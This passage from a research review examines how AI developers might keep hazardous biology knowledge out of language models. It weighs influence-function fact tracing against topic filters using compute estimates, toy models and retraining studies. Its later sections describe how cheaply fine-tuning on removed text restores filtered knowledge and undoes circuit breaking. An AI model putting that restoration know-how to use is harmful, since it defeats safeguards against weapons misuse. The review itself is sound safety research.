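Most of the recent savings come from compressing gradients. For each layer of a model, the gradient is a grid of numbers. LoRIF approximates this grid by multiplying one column by one row, so a 64-by-64 grid can be stored as 128 numbers instead of 4,096. On OLMo-3, the approximation cut the index from 1,639 GiB to 81 GiB. One training step on the retrieved examples then raised the answer's probability by an average of 0.50%, down only slightly from 0.55% with the larger index. At the same size per passage, the index for 15 trillion tokens would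 shrink from 8.2 petabytes to about 1.4 petabytes.

Compression saves little computing time, because LoRIF still has to compute every gradient before compressing it. The 68 hours were on one H200, which has the same processor as an H100 but more memory. Each of the 2.2 million examples had at most 1,024 tokens, so the run covered at most 2.25 billion tokens and took at least 30 chip-hours per billion. At that rate, scoring 550 billion tokens would take at least 16,600 chip-hours, slightly more than O'Brien and colleagues used to train a model of about the same size. This fits the estimate that scoring takes roughly as much computing as one more pass of training.

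The gap in compute between tracing and topic filtering widens as models grow, because a filter's compute doesn't depend on the size of the model. Li and colleagues' tracing method, LoRIF, took 186 hours on two H200s to index at most 1.95 billion tokens for a 70-billion-parameter model, or about 190 chip-hours per billion. At that rate, 15 trillion tokens would take 2.9 million chip-hours. Training the model on that much text would take about 3.1 million by the 6PD formula. O'Brien and colleagues' filter would need about 79,000 chip-hours for 15 trillion tokens if it flagged the same share of documents, or 2.5% of the compute for that training run. But Li and colleagues ran their large-scale tests only on fine-tuning data, so LoRIF's compute needs and accuracy on a full pretraining corpus are still uncertain.

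Open software has also made scoring faster. EleutherAI's library Bergson can collect, compress and store gradients for later searches. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *dattri-LLM* that their library ran a simple gradient comparison 1.4 to 8.9 times as fast as Bergson, depending on model size. Across all the methods they tested, their library averaged 3.2 times the speed of the fastest competitor, and it could handle a model with 110 billion parameters on four H200 GPUs.

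Part of the gain comes from using the smaller of two exact representations of a gradient. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full gradient has 16.8 million entries. The layer's inputs and the gradients at its outputs contain the same information in 8,192 numbers per token, or 4.2 million for a text of 512 tokens. At 2,048 tokens the two forms are the same size, and for longer texts the full gradient is smaller.

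Coalson and colleagues used a version of Kronfluence, one of the libraries that dattri-LLM outperformed. If a threefold speedup carried over to their experiment, the 31,900 chip-hours for a 1-billion-parameter model would fall to about 10,000. But Liu and colleagues measured speed on just 512 sequences of 512 tokens, and their fastest settings compress the gradients, which can reduce accuracy.

Their library can also record gradients while a model trains, with almost no extra computation. This could replace the separate scoring pass, but the gradients would come from different stages of training, including some before the model had learned the fact.

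*GRASP* (2026) also uses compressed gradients, but it predicts the effect of changing a whole group of documents. This is closer to what a developer needs to know before deleting them, because removing one document can have little effect if near-duplicates remain.

### Training a model first

Unlike a topic filter, an influence function needs a trained model to compute gradients. A developer who uses one to remove hazardous knowledge must train a model on the unfiltered text, trace the hazardous facts to documents, delete those documents and train again. Using a smaller model for the tracing greatly reduces the compute needed for the first training run. For a 6.9-billion-parameter model and 550 billion tokens, the compute required, in chip-hours, would be roughly as follows.

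| Step | Topic filter | Tracing with a full-size model | Tracing with a stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on the unfiltered text | None | 15,632 | 360 |
| Choose what to delete | 2,880 | At least 16,600 | 4,125 |
| Train the clean model | 15,632 | 15,632 | 15,632 |
| Total | 18,500 | At least 47,900 | 20,100 |

The full-size column uses LoRIF's rate for a 7-billion-parameter model, and the stand-in column uses Coalson and colleagues' rate for 160 million parameters. The estimate of 360 chip-hours is based on training time falling in proportion to the number of parameters, which is probably optimistic because small models use chips less efficiently. The last training run takes the same compute in every column because O'Brien and colleagues repeated some of the remaining text to make up for what they deleted.

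Under these assumptions, tracing with the full-size model costs about 2.6 times as much as filtering, while tracing with a small stand-in model costs 9% more than filtering. The cost of tracing therefore depends largely on whether a small model can identify the documents that influence a large one.

A model of one size can apparently stand in for a model of another size when selecting toxic tokens. Coalson and colleagues used models of several sizes to select the tokens, then retrained models of other sizes with those selections. The choice of stand-in never changed the average toxicity score by more than 0.044 on a scale from 0 to 1.

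But toxic language is common and even small models learn it, whereas individual facts are harder to learn. Chang and colleagues' model with 154 million parameters recalled 16% of the facts in their collection, compared with 32% for the model with 8 billion. A developer can trace a fact that the stand-in doesn't know, since the gradient can still be used to find what would make the correct answer more likely. In the search over Wikipedia sentences, the 8-billion-parameter model had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.379 for facts it got wrong and 0.358 for those it got right. The greater problem is that small models rely more on guesses from names, so the documents that influence a stand-in may not be the ones that would teach the fact to a larger model.

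A developer who already has a model trained on much of the same text can use it instead of training another. Coalson and colleagues add that corpora mostly grow by addition, so a developer can keep the old scores and score only the new text. But Matlin and colleagues point out that the toxicity experiment does not show whether influence scoring beats a token classifier that needs little compute, once the compute for scoring is included.

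### Searching for facts without gradients

Keyword search takes far less compute than influence scoring to find documents that state a fact, and it is usually more accurate. It needs only an index of the words in each document, which ordinary processors can build. Searching by meaning requires running each passage through a small model once and storing one short vector for it. Gecko's vectors have 768 numbers, compared with TrackStar's 65,536, so at the same precision Gecko's index of C4 would take up about 1 terabyte and TrackStar's 87.

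Li and colleagues measured a similar difference on OLMo-3. A search that compared the model's internal representations of each text needed 17 GiB of storage and answered 1,000 queries in 7 seconds. But a training step on the examples it found raised the probability of the answer by 0.14%, compared with 0.50% for examples found with the smaller LoRIF index.

Coalson and colleagues suggest that a developer could also use a search that takes little compute to choose which documents to score with gradients. O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list flagged about 8.5% of their corpus. If those documents contain 8.5% of the tokens, that leaves 47 billion tokens to score. At LoRIF's rate for a 7-billion-parameter model, this would take at least 1,400 chip-hours, about half as many as the whole topic-filtering run. Flagged documents may be longer than average, which would increase the chip-hours needed.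 Influence scoring would then replace the classifier as the filter's second stage. The keyword search would miss any influential document without the listed terms, and the developer would still need a trained model.

### Writing the list of facts

Each tracing query consists of a prompt and its correct answer, so someone has to write down every dangerous fact. For harmless facts, Chang and colleagues could use a public database compiled from Wikipedia. They wrote 97 sentence templates to turn 1.2 million of its facts into queries. No one could responsibly publish a similar database of hazardous facts. If specialists wrote 10,000 hazardous facts at 15 minutes each, they would need 2,500 hours, or more than a year of one person's work, plus time for checking.

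O'Brien and colleagues produced their keyword list almost automatically. They started with 15,231 research papers from a set that WMDP's creators share only with registered users. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extracted technical terms from the papers and then checked whether each term was relevant to biological risk. The researchers kept a term only if at least 40% of its uses in their labelled collection were in the risk-related papers.

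A leaked list of dangerous facts would also do more harm than a leaked keyword list. The keywords are ordinary technical vocabulary, and O'Brien and colleagues printed a sample of 100 in their paper. The fact list would put the information the developer wants to remove into one short file, with answers experts had already checked. The search results would be sensitive too, since they show where to find documents about each fact. A developer would have to restrict access to the list and the results, which would make it harder for outside auditors to check the work or for companies to share one list.

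A developer could avoid needing such a list by averaging the gradients of many less sensitive questions, much as Coalson and colleagues did with examples of toxic text. But tracing would then target a whole topic again and lose the precision that makes it attractive.

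## Facts stated many times, reworded, or left to be inferred

Deleting every document that a tracer finds for a list of dangerous facts may not keep those facts out of a model trained on the remaining text. The model could still learn them from copies the tracer missed, from texts that state them in other words, or by inference from texts that never state them.

### A toy model of repetition

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers don't come from an experiment. Suppose n documents in a corpus state a fact, and each has a 5% chance of teaching it to the model, independently of the others. The model misses the fact only if all n documents fail to teach it, so the chance that it learns the fact is

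1 − 0.95ⁿ

For 200 documents, the chance is 99.997%. Deleting some of them has the following effects.

| Share deleted | Documents left | Chance that the model learns the fact | Fall in that chance from deleting one more document |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 99.997% | 0.0002 percentage points |
| 69% | 62 | 96% | 0.2 percentage points |
| 90% | 20 | 64% | 1.9 percentage points |
| 99% | 2 | 10% | 4.8 percentage points |

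The 69% in the second row is the recall Chen and colleagues measured for FASTTRACK. Finding 69% of the documents would hardly change the outcome here, since the developer would have to find 187 of the 200 to bring the chance below one half.

The last column gives the leave-one-out effect, which is the change from training without one document. Influence functions are meant to estimate this effect. When 200 documents state the fact, removing any one of them lowers the chance by about two in a million. If only one document stated it, removing that document would lower the chance by five in a hundred, about 27,000 times as much. So the leave-one-out effect is closest to zero for the facts that the model is most likely to learn from the corpus.

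In real models, the effects of repeated exposures aren't independent, because the model partly forgets each small gain before the next exposure. Chang, Park and colleagues infer that there is a "learnability threshold", an interval between exposures long enough for each gain to vanish before the next. A model would never learn a fact that appeared less often than this, however long it trained. Cutting 200 documents to 2 might therefore prevent the model from learning the fact at all, whereas the toy model leaves a 10% chance. But removing half the documents about a very common fact might achieve nothing, because the rest would still appear close enough together for the model to learn it.

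The threshold also depends on the batch size, which is the number of texts the model processes in each training step. When Chang, Park and colleagues cut the batch size to a sixteenth, the estimated interval became dozens of times shorter. Developers usually pretrain with large batches, which should help their models learn from copies that are far apart.

### Single documents and groups

*Generalized Group Data Attribution* (2024) likewise notes that in real training sets with billions of examples, leaving out one is unlikely to change a model's outputs by a statistically significant amount. A developer would delete many documents at once, so the effect of the whole group matters more. In the toy model, the 200 leave-one-out effects add up to 0.04 percentage points, but deleting all 200 documents lowers the chance of learning the fact by almost 100 points. The survey *Training Data Influence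 Analysis and Estimation* (2022) describes the same pattern in real models, where a group of related examples can have a much larger effect than the sum of its members' effects.

Most tracing methods nevertheless assume that individual effects add up, as *STRIDE* (2026) points out. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a correction for pairs of examples:

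effect of removing a group ≈ sum of individual scores + ½ × sum of pair scores

A pair's score is positive if the two examples push the model in directions that have a similar effect on the query. For 200 near-identical documents, the first sum has 200 terms and the second has 200 × 200, or 40,000, so the correction matters more as the group grows. Heo and colleagues retrained models without various groups of examples and found that the corrected estimate predicted the results better than the plain sum in all six settings. The largest model they tested was a small image classifier, so it is unclear how well the correction would work for a large language model.

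A ranking can still work when each document's effect is tiny. Each of the 200 documents in the toy model still has slightly more effect than an irrelevant page, and TrackStar rescales gradients to a common length before comparing them. But noise can hide small differences more easily, which may be why EK-FAC's recall fell in Yu and colleagues' tests when more documents taught each fact.

*STRIDE* also gives some evidence for tracing. In several datasets, a small fraction of the training examples accounted for most of the influence on an output. If this also holds for facts in a pretraining corpus, a tracer could ignore most of the text. But the rest could still be a lot of text, since even a thousandth of C4 is 365,000 passages.

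### How often real corpora repeat a fact

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) counted the pretraining documents relevant to each of thousands of trivia questions. A document was considered relevant if it mentioned both the subject of the question and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. Many of the questions had between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of the questions with about 10 relevant documents and more than 55% of those with about 10,000.

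Kandpal and colleagues then tested whether the documents caused the difference. They sampled 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted every relevant document from C4, and trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on the rest. Its accuracy fell sharply on the questions that originally had many relevant documents. Deletion can therefore remove even common facts, but here it removed about 30% of the corpus, and much of that text probably didn't state the facts. When they checked 300 relevant documents by hand, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some useful information.

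*Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) found a weaker effect from a narrower deletion. The researchers identified facts that each of two OLMo 2 models had learned during a particular stretch of training. They then repeated that stretch from early checkpoints (saved copies of the models) after replacing every document that mentioned both names in one of the facts, which changed 0.5% to 4.7% of the documents. The models still learned many of the facts. Their accuracy stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above what they would have scored by always guessing the most common answer for the type of question. Accuracy fell to that level only when the researchers replaced every document that mentioned either name, or 17% to 44% of the text.

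Nadkarni and colleagues changed only the text used in the latest stretch of training. Their models had already trained on earlier documents, some of which probably stated the same facts, so the experiment may overstate how well facts survive deletion from a whole corpus. Kandpal and colleagues avoided this problem by training from scratch. Nadkarni and colleagues also suggest that a model could link two names through a chain of other documents.

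A similar test on multiple-choice exam questions used search methods to choose which documents to replace. For the 7-billion-parameter model, replacing the documents that BM25 ranked highly lowered accuracy on the selected MMLU questions from 85% to 47%, while replacing those chosen by a neural search method lowered it to 57%. Guessing the most common answer would have scored 27%, so in both cases the model still benefited from text that the search missed or from earlier learning.

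### Rewordings

Much of what a corpus contains about an idea is other people's explanations of it, such as the blog posts, textbook chapters and forum answers that may follow a research paper. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) call these "auxiliary views". They collected 36 recent papers, court opinions and medical case reports that OLMo 2 had not seen, and had another model write auxiliary views of each. They then continued training OLMo 2 on different mixtures of these texts, with the same number of relevant tokens in each mixture.

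In the set-up closest to real pretraining, the 7-billion-parameter model began with 34.3% accuracy on multiple-choice questions about facts in the documents. Training on the original documents raised this to 37.2%, and including paraphrases raised it to 37.5%. Training on only the auxiliary views, without the originals, raised it to 42.3%, even though the views contained the exact answer phrases less often. That model was worse than the others at completing sentences close to the original wording, so it had apparently learned the content better than the phrasing.

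The gains are modest and come from a short training run, but they suggest that deleting a source document and its copies may do little once other people have explained its contents. The problem may also grow with model size, because auxiliary views gave little benefit to a 1-billion-parameter model and helped a 32-billion-parameter model more than a 7-billion-parameter one.

Simple paraphrases seem to matter less. Allen-Zhu and Li found that paraphrasing raised recall of invented biographies from 9.7% to 96.6%, but Chang, Park and colleagues saw no lasting advantage over identical copies. Lee and colleagues attribute the disagreement to batch size. In their tests, paraphrases helped with small batches, but the benefit had mostly disappeared at a batch size of 256. Real pretraining usually uses larger batches, so a paraphrase there may teach a fact about as well as another copy would.

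Variety can also affect how well a model uses a fact. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), models trained on varied statements of a fact answered more questions correctly about applying it or combining it with other knowledge than models trained on one repeated statement. Hazardous knowledge is dangerous mainly because people can apply it, so the reworded texts may be especially important to remove.

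Reworded statements of a fact are harder to find than exact copies. A search for exact copies misses a sentence if someone has changed a quotation mark or moved a line break, so *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) treats counts from such searches as a minimum. Developers usually remove duplicates before training, but *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) notes that near-duplicates, paraphrased templates and pages with the same meaning remain. BM25 can handle small changes, but larger ones reduce its recall. When Chen and colleagues used a program to paraphrase their queries, the share of all supporting texts that BM25 returned in its top 25 results fell from 52% to 42%, while FASTTRACK's recall stayed at 69%.

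Similar examples can make up for deleted ones even if they don't state the same fact. *When unlearning is free* (2025) removed 30 reading-comprehension questions from the training data of BERT, an older language model, and retrained it. The more closely the remaining examples resembled the removed ones, the better the model answered the removed questions. Each question came with a passage containing the answer, so the test measured skill at finding answers more than memory for facts.

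A model may still know a fact after developers correctly delete the specified data and retrain. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should use "machine unlearning" only for removing the influence of a specified set of training data. The standard of success is a model retrained without that set. They point out that such a model may correctly answer questions about the deleted material if duplicates, paraphrases or independent sources remain. This result is acceptable to someone who wants a company to stop using their data, but it is a failure for a developer who wants a model not to know something dangerous.

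The boundary of a fact is also unclear. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model made to forget that Paris is the capital of France should also avoid saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. A developer who traces facts has to make many such decisions, since a document can teach a fact that it entails but doesn't state.

### Facts that no document states

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi et al., 2024) tested whether a model could learn a fact that no training document stated. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements of the distance and direction between known cities and five places with labels such as "City 50337". One of the five places was Paris. The known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that no single statement would reveal the answer, and the researchers added noise to the distances.

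The training set had 25,225 examples, or 5,045 for each hidden city. The researchers then asked the models what City 50337 was, without showing them any of the distances or letting them reason in writing. Ten fine-tuned models named the right city 56% of the time on average across all five cities. They could also use what they had inferred. When asked to choose a common food in the hidden city, they gave the right option a 57% probability, even when the wrong options came from neighbouring countries.

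A tracer that looks for documents stating that City 50337 is Paris would find nothing to delete. Removing one distance would make almost no difference, because thousands of others imply the same location. A keyword search would work here because every relevant document contains the label "City 50337", but evidence for a real fact may have no such label.

Treutlein and colleagues also ran an experiment without labels. They trained models on 6,000 lists of inputs and outputs, each produced by one of two hidden arithmetic functions, such as subtracting 1 or multiplying by 3. The text didn't name the functions or mention that there were two. The models identified the correct pair in multiple-choice questions more often than a baseline, but still did poorly. In another test, the models had to infer a coin's bias from individual flips. It takes at least 122 flips to distinguish a coin that lands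 heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time with 90% confidence. The researchers could identify the coin from the probabilities the models gave to the two options for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) studies models' related ability to use facts from earlier training to explain examples they see later. It also cites evidence that models can describe a behaviour after training only on examples of it.

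These experiments used concentrated data about simple puzzles. Treutlein and colleagues judged that 2024 models were unlikely to infer anything as complex as a real hazardous fact, and relevant clues in a pretraining corpus would be mixed with far more irrelevant text. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to compare them, and current models are much more capable than either. It is unknown how far this ability now extends to dangerous knowledge, and deleting only statements of a fact does not protect against a model inferring it from other text.

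### How topic filters compare

If 200 documents about a subject state a fact in different ways, a topic filter can remove them all by their shared vocabulary, without recognizing each statement of the fact. O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list had 98% recall on labelled test sets. In the toy model, that recall would leave 4 of the 200 documents and a 19% chance that the trained model learns the fact, compared with a 96% chance at FASTTRACK's recall.

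That comparison favours the filter, because most documents in the test sets were clearly about the subject or clearly not. A filter is more likely to miss a hazardous passage in a long document about something else. Suppose a developer wanted to keep a model from learning that Carleton College is in the USA and filtered out pages about American colleges. The biography of a novelist who studied at Carleton before moving to New York could easily pass the filter and still help teach the fact, but a search for the college's name would find it.

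Rewording can defeat a topic filter too. O'Brien and colleagues took their filter terms from research papers, so a blog post explaining the same idea in everyday language might contain too few of them to trigger the filter. An English keyword list and an English text search can both miss translations, computer code and tables.

With either approach, a model may still infer a removed dangerous fact from permitted science. Treutlein and colleagues give the example of standard laboratory protocols, which might contain indirect evidence about the fact. A topic filter that keeps general biology will keep some of this evidence, but a broad filter removes much more of it than a tracer that deletes only statements of the fact. The WMDP benchmark's proposal to remove "yellow" knowledge relies on this advantage.

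### What influence scores can add

Influence functions can avoid some of these problems because they don't require a document to state the fact or share its words. The best evidence comes from grammar. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied 15 grammatical patterns in small models trained on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each pattern, they set aside the sentences that directly showed it and used EK-FAC to find the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus. They then removed those 60,000 sentences and retrained the model from scratch.

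Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy on the pattern more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency. This was true for all 15 patterns and all five starting models, with a median difference of about 12 percentage points. Removing the influential sentences also lowered accuracy more than removing 60,000 sentences that BM25 had chosen for their shared words. For the five patterns with enough direct examples to compare, it lowered accuracy more than removing 60,000 direct examples.

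The damage was also fairly specific. Removing the indirect evidence for a pattern lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, while removing the evidence for a different pattern lowered it by only 0.3 points. A content search would probably have missed most of the indirect evidence, because those sentences shared only slightly more words with the test sentences than random sentences did.

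Influence scores might find indirect evidence for a hazardous fact in the same way, but many sentences support a grammatical pattern, while a fact may depend on a few specific clues. The models had only about 67 million parameters, and some of the largest drops were on patterns they had barely learned. Deleting 2.5% of a corpus for each fact would also soon remove more text than a topic filter does, unless the deletions largely overlapped.

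A developer can also train on the reduced corpus, test whether the model still knows the fact, and trace it again. In the toy model, finding 90% of the documents in each round would leave 20 after the first round and 2 after the second. Each of the 20 remaining documents has about 10,000 times the leave-one-out effect that it had among 200, which should make the second round easier. But the tracer missed these documents the first time, perhaps because of unusual wording. If the second round found only half of them, the chance of learning the fact would still be 40%.

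Each extra round with a full-size model would take at least twice as much compute as training the model once. A small stand-in would take far less, but if it can't learn from reworded texts or indirect evidence, it might not show that a larger model can. Lee and colleagues found that their smallest model gained little from auxiliary views, and Treutlein and colleagues found that the weaker of their two models was worse at inferring facts from indirect evidence.

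Tracing should work best on facts that few documents state. If five documents state a fact in the toy model, the model has a 23% chance of learning it, and deleting four of them lowers this to 5%. Many specialist facts, especially new ones, probably appear in few documents. Lee and colleagues note that recent research lacks the explanations that surround established knowledge. A developer might therefore be able to remove a newly published hazardous finding by deleting a handful of documents. Once reviews, blogs and textbooks have explained it, the developer would have many more documents to find before the next training run.

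## Retraining tests of document filters for whole topics

Several teams have run retraining tests of filters that delete whole documents about a broad subject. Fact tracing has to outperform these filters to justify its extra compute.

### The filters in *Deep Ignorance*

O'Brien and colleagues published the most detailed of these tests in 2025 and revised it in 2026. They trained a series of 6.9-billion-parameter models on their 550-billion-token corpus, changing only the filter. They added extra science data to the later training stage, the last 50 billion tokens, so that the unfiltered model would do reasonably well on WMDP's biology questions.

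Their two-stage pipeline keeps documents with fewer than two of the listed technical terms and passes the rest to the ModernBERT classifier. The classifier estimates the probability that text contains unwanted knowledge, and the pipeline deletes a document if the estimate for any part of it exceeds 1.05%.

Such a low threshold removes a lot of harmless text so that the filter misses very little hazardous text. The researchers trained the classifier on about 198,000 labelled documents, mostly scientific papers and versions of those papers rewritten as lectures, exams and articles. A larger language model labelled the web pages in the set, following similarly cautious instructions to mark borderline pages as unsafe and to lean towards unsafe on technical text about Covid-19.

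The strong filter skips the classifier and deletes every document with two or more listed terms. It removed 8.42% of the web documents and 9.36% of the later-stage documents. The weak filter treats the web text the same way but uses the classifier on the later stage, where it removed 4.96%. To keep the share of scientific text about the same, the researchers replaced the removed documents with ones that contained listed terms but had passed the classifier. An extra-weak filter uses the classifier in both stages with a threshold of 0.5, and removed 0.94% of the web documents and 2.02% of the later ones.

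EleutherAI's *deep ignorance unfiltered*, the public page for the baseline model, lists the scores. The two hazardous-biology tests are the 868 harder multiple-choice questions and a set of 1,076 questions that the model answers without seeing the options. Guessing scores 25% on both.

| Filter | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
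|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Extra-weak | 38.0% | 29.4% | 44.1% | 55.8% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |

When the answer options were hidden, the strong filter reduced accuracy to chance, and the weak filter removed about 84% of the baseline's margin over chance. On the multiple-choice questions, both filters left the models 9 or 10 points above chance, half the baseline's margin or slightly more. O'Brien and colleagues suspected that part of this remaining margin may be skill at choosing between options, because an attack on the models' internal activations raised the multiple-choice scores but not the scores with the options hidden.

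The weak filter's lower multiple-choice score doesn't show that it removed more knowledge than the strong filter. With 868 questions, a score near 35% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the difference could easily be noise.

The filtered models could also have done badly because they had seen fewer exam-style texts. To test this, the researchers trained the baseline and the weakly filtered model further on almost 100,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that contained listed terms. Both models gained about two points on the harder questions, but the gap between them stayed at about ten points, so the filtered model apparently lacked the knowledge itself.

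### Narrow and broad filters

The extra-weak filter removed about 3.9 million web documents, compared with 34.5 million for the strong filter. It still achieved 65% of the strong filter's reduction on the multiple-choice questions and 59% with the options hidden. A developer who worries about deleting too much can therefore raise a classifier's threshold before trying tracing.

The rest of the strong filter's effect required deleting another 31 million web documents, most of which were probably harmless. A tracer that could pick out the few that mattered would improve on this filter. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small subset of training documents, which would make the relevant ones easier to find. They use this idea to explain why filtering works on knowledge but does little to prevent toxic language or willingness to help with harmful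 requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* draws a similar contrast between broad domains of knowledge, where filtering seems more effective, and narrower behaviours.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) compared narrow and broad filters under tighter control. Protein language models learn by filling in hidden parts of amino acid sequences. Biologists use them for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein. Databases record which organism each protein comes from, so a filter for viral proteins needs no keyword list or trained classifier.

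The researchers trained models with the ESM-2 design at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, each on about 315 billion tokens. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives from other organisms, about 4.8% of the entries. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, 0.11% of the entries.

At 650 million parameters, the narrowest filter raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.102 and the broadest raised it by 0.161. Removing 42 times as many entries had only 1.6 times the effect. But when the researchers removed only some viral families, the damage stayed largely within those families. A narrow filter is efficient if the developer knows exactly what to remove. Fact tracing requires the same knowledge when someone writes the list of dangerous facts.

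Filtering did almost no harm to performance on non-viral proteins, where the loss changed by no more than 0.008 at any model size. The researchers also compared the models' predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements. In the 3-billion-parameter model, filtering lowered the average correlation by 0.124 for viral proteins and hardly changed it for the others. The viral average makes the effect look more widespread than it was, because most of the decline came from retroviruses, the only family for which the researchers could be confident of any decline.

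The effect of filtering also grew with model size. Between the smallest and largest models, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without a filter but by only 0.071 with one. On non-viral proteins, the filtered models kept 99% of the improvement.

These results probably show filtering at its best. Proteins come with reliable labels and aren't paraphrased the way text is. The researchers also kept only one representative from each cluster of similar sequences, so their data had much less repetition than web text. They trained each model only once and for fewer steps than the original ESM-2, though the gap between filtered and unfiltered models was still widening when training stopped.

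### A better detector that made filtering worse

A filter that does well on labelled documents can still fail when someone trains a model on what it leaves behind. The clearest example comes from Anthropic, where Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They tested six ways of detecting it, including:

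- a small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, prompted with a written description of harmful content
- a comparison between an ordinary model and one specialized in harmful text, which flags documents that the specialized model predicts much better
- fastText, a very cheap classifier that looks at pairs of neighbouring words
- a list of names that call for caution, which scores a document by how densely they appear in it

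Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents for testing, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the harmless documents by answering ordinary chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, and a version of it without refusal training produced the harmful ones by answering WMDP questions. They then calculated an F1 score for every method except the list of names. The F1 score is 2PR/(P + R), which is high only if both precision P and recall R are high. The prompted Sonnet scored highest, at 0.96, followed by the small fine-tuned model at 0.94.

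Running Sonnet on the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so the researchers scanned it with the small model. They also tried adding Sonnet as a second step and, separately, adding the list of names. For each version, they trained a model on filtered text and compared it with a model trained on the same number of unfiltered examples.

Adding the detector with the best F1 score made the filter ineffective, and the resulting model did slightly better on the WMDP questions than the model trained without a filter. Chen and colleagues suggest that real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic ones, and that a prompt may not capture a subtle definition of harm as well as labelled examples do. The F1 test may also have favoured Sonnet, since almost the same model had written the synthetic documents. The second step may have put hazardous documents back into the corpus by clearing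 ones that the small model had correctly flagged. This could explain why the filter stopped working, but not the slightly higher score, which may be noise.

Adding the list of names did not consistently improve results either, perhaps because the small model already caught most of the documents containing those names. This is weak evidence about tracing, because a list of names is much cruder than a list of facts, but it suggests that some narrow searches will mostly find documents that a good topic filter has already removed.

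The researchers therefore used the small model alone. At the threshold they chose, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They report this as a 33% reduction because they count only the margin over the 25% that guessing would score:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 = 33%

Each score has an uncertainty of 0.4 points. If that is a standard error, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 44%. The unfiltered model's score was also low to begin with. The same calculation gives a 46% reduction for O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter on the full set of WMDP biology questions, where accuracy fell from 52.8% to 39.9%. But the two experiments used different models, and Chen and colleagues do not say how large theirs was or how much text their filter removed.

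### Putting the knowledge back

To test how hard it is to restore the missing knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 24,453 papers from the collection used to generate WMDP's questions. They trained for two passes over the papers, a total of 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. Every model improved, but the filtered models still scored noticeably below the baseline.

The study compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal activations when it processes the unwanted subject. Before any attack, circuit breaking lowered the multiple-choice score to 29.5%, further than any filter did. But a little fine-tuning on papers on that subject brought the score back to the baseline. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the circuit breaking, but it didn't change the filtered models' scores.

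In the revised paper, O'Brien and colleagues add an attack that uses the deleted text. They fine-tuned the weakly filtered model on the 80,000 later-stage documents that the classifier had scored as most hazardous. For the same number of tokens, these documents restored less knowledge than the WMDP papers did. Even these top-scoring documents apparently contained a lot of text that didn't help with the questions. The researchers expect the difference to shrink for an attacker who has everything the filter removed.

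Resisting 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not much protection, because those steps are cheap. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such run costs about $50 in chip time and that reversing the filter would cost less than $100. By comparison, making the WMDP questions and datasets cost more than $200,000. O'Brien and colleagues agree that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands, and they expect the supply of good text to be the main obstacle.

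Suitable data is easier to find for proteins because most of it is public. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on the removed sequences, the models regained almost all the lost ability. Recovery took more compute as the models grew, but cost less than $80 even at 3 billion parameters. They conclude that filtering alone is not a robust safeguard for these models and that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data.

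A fact that a developer removed by tracing could be even easier to restore. Undoing a topic filter means teaching the model a whole field, which takes a lot of text. A model that lacks only one fact in a field it otherwise knows well might need just a few documents.

### Adding suppression to a filter

O'Brien and colleagues tried to make filtered models harder to retrain by adding biology papers rewritten with false information to the later stage of training. They hoped that a model trained on false information would be slower to learn the correct information. The false papers had no convincing benefit and often raised the models' WMDP scores. The researchers suspect that the papers made the models more familiar with the subject, which improved their guesses.

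Glarou and Jaggi (2026) had more success with a simpler method in *DETER*. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge and biology as the neighbouring subject to keep. They used a classifier to rank the documents in an educational web corpus by medical content and removed the top 20%, measured in tokens. They then trained models with 113 million to about 1 billion parameters on the rest. After every 50 steps of ordinary training, they took one suppression step on the most medical of the removed documents, which reversed the usual update to make that text less likely.

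They measured resistance as the number of tokens of medical papers a model had to be fine-tuned on before its loss on other medical papers matched that of an unfiltered model. They also measured how much worse each model did on exam-style questions before fine-tuning, using the probability it gave to the correct answers. The table below shows the results for the largest models. The middle row is for the filtered model with a standard unlearning method applied after training.

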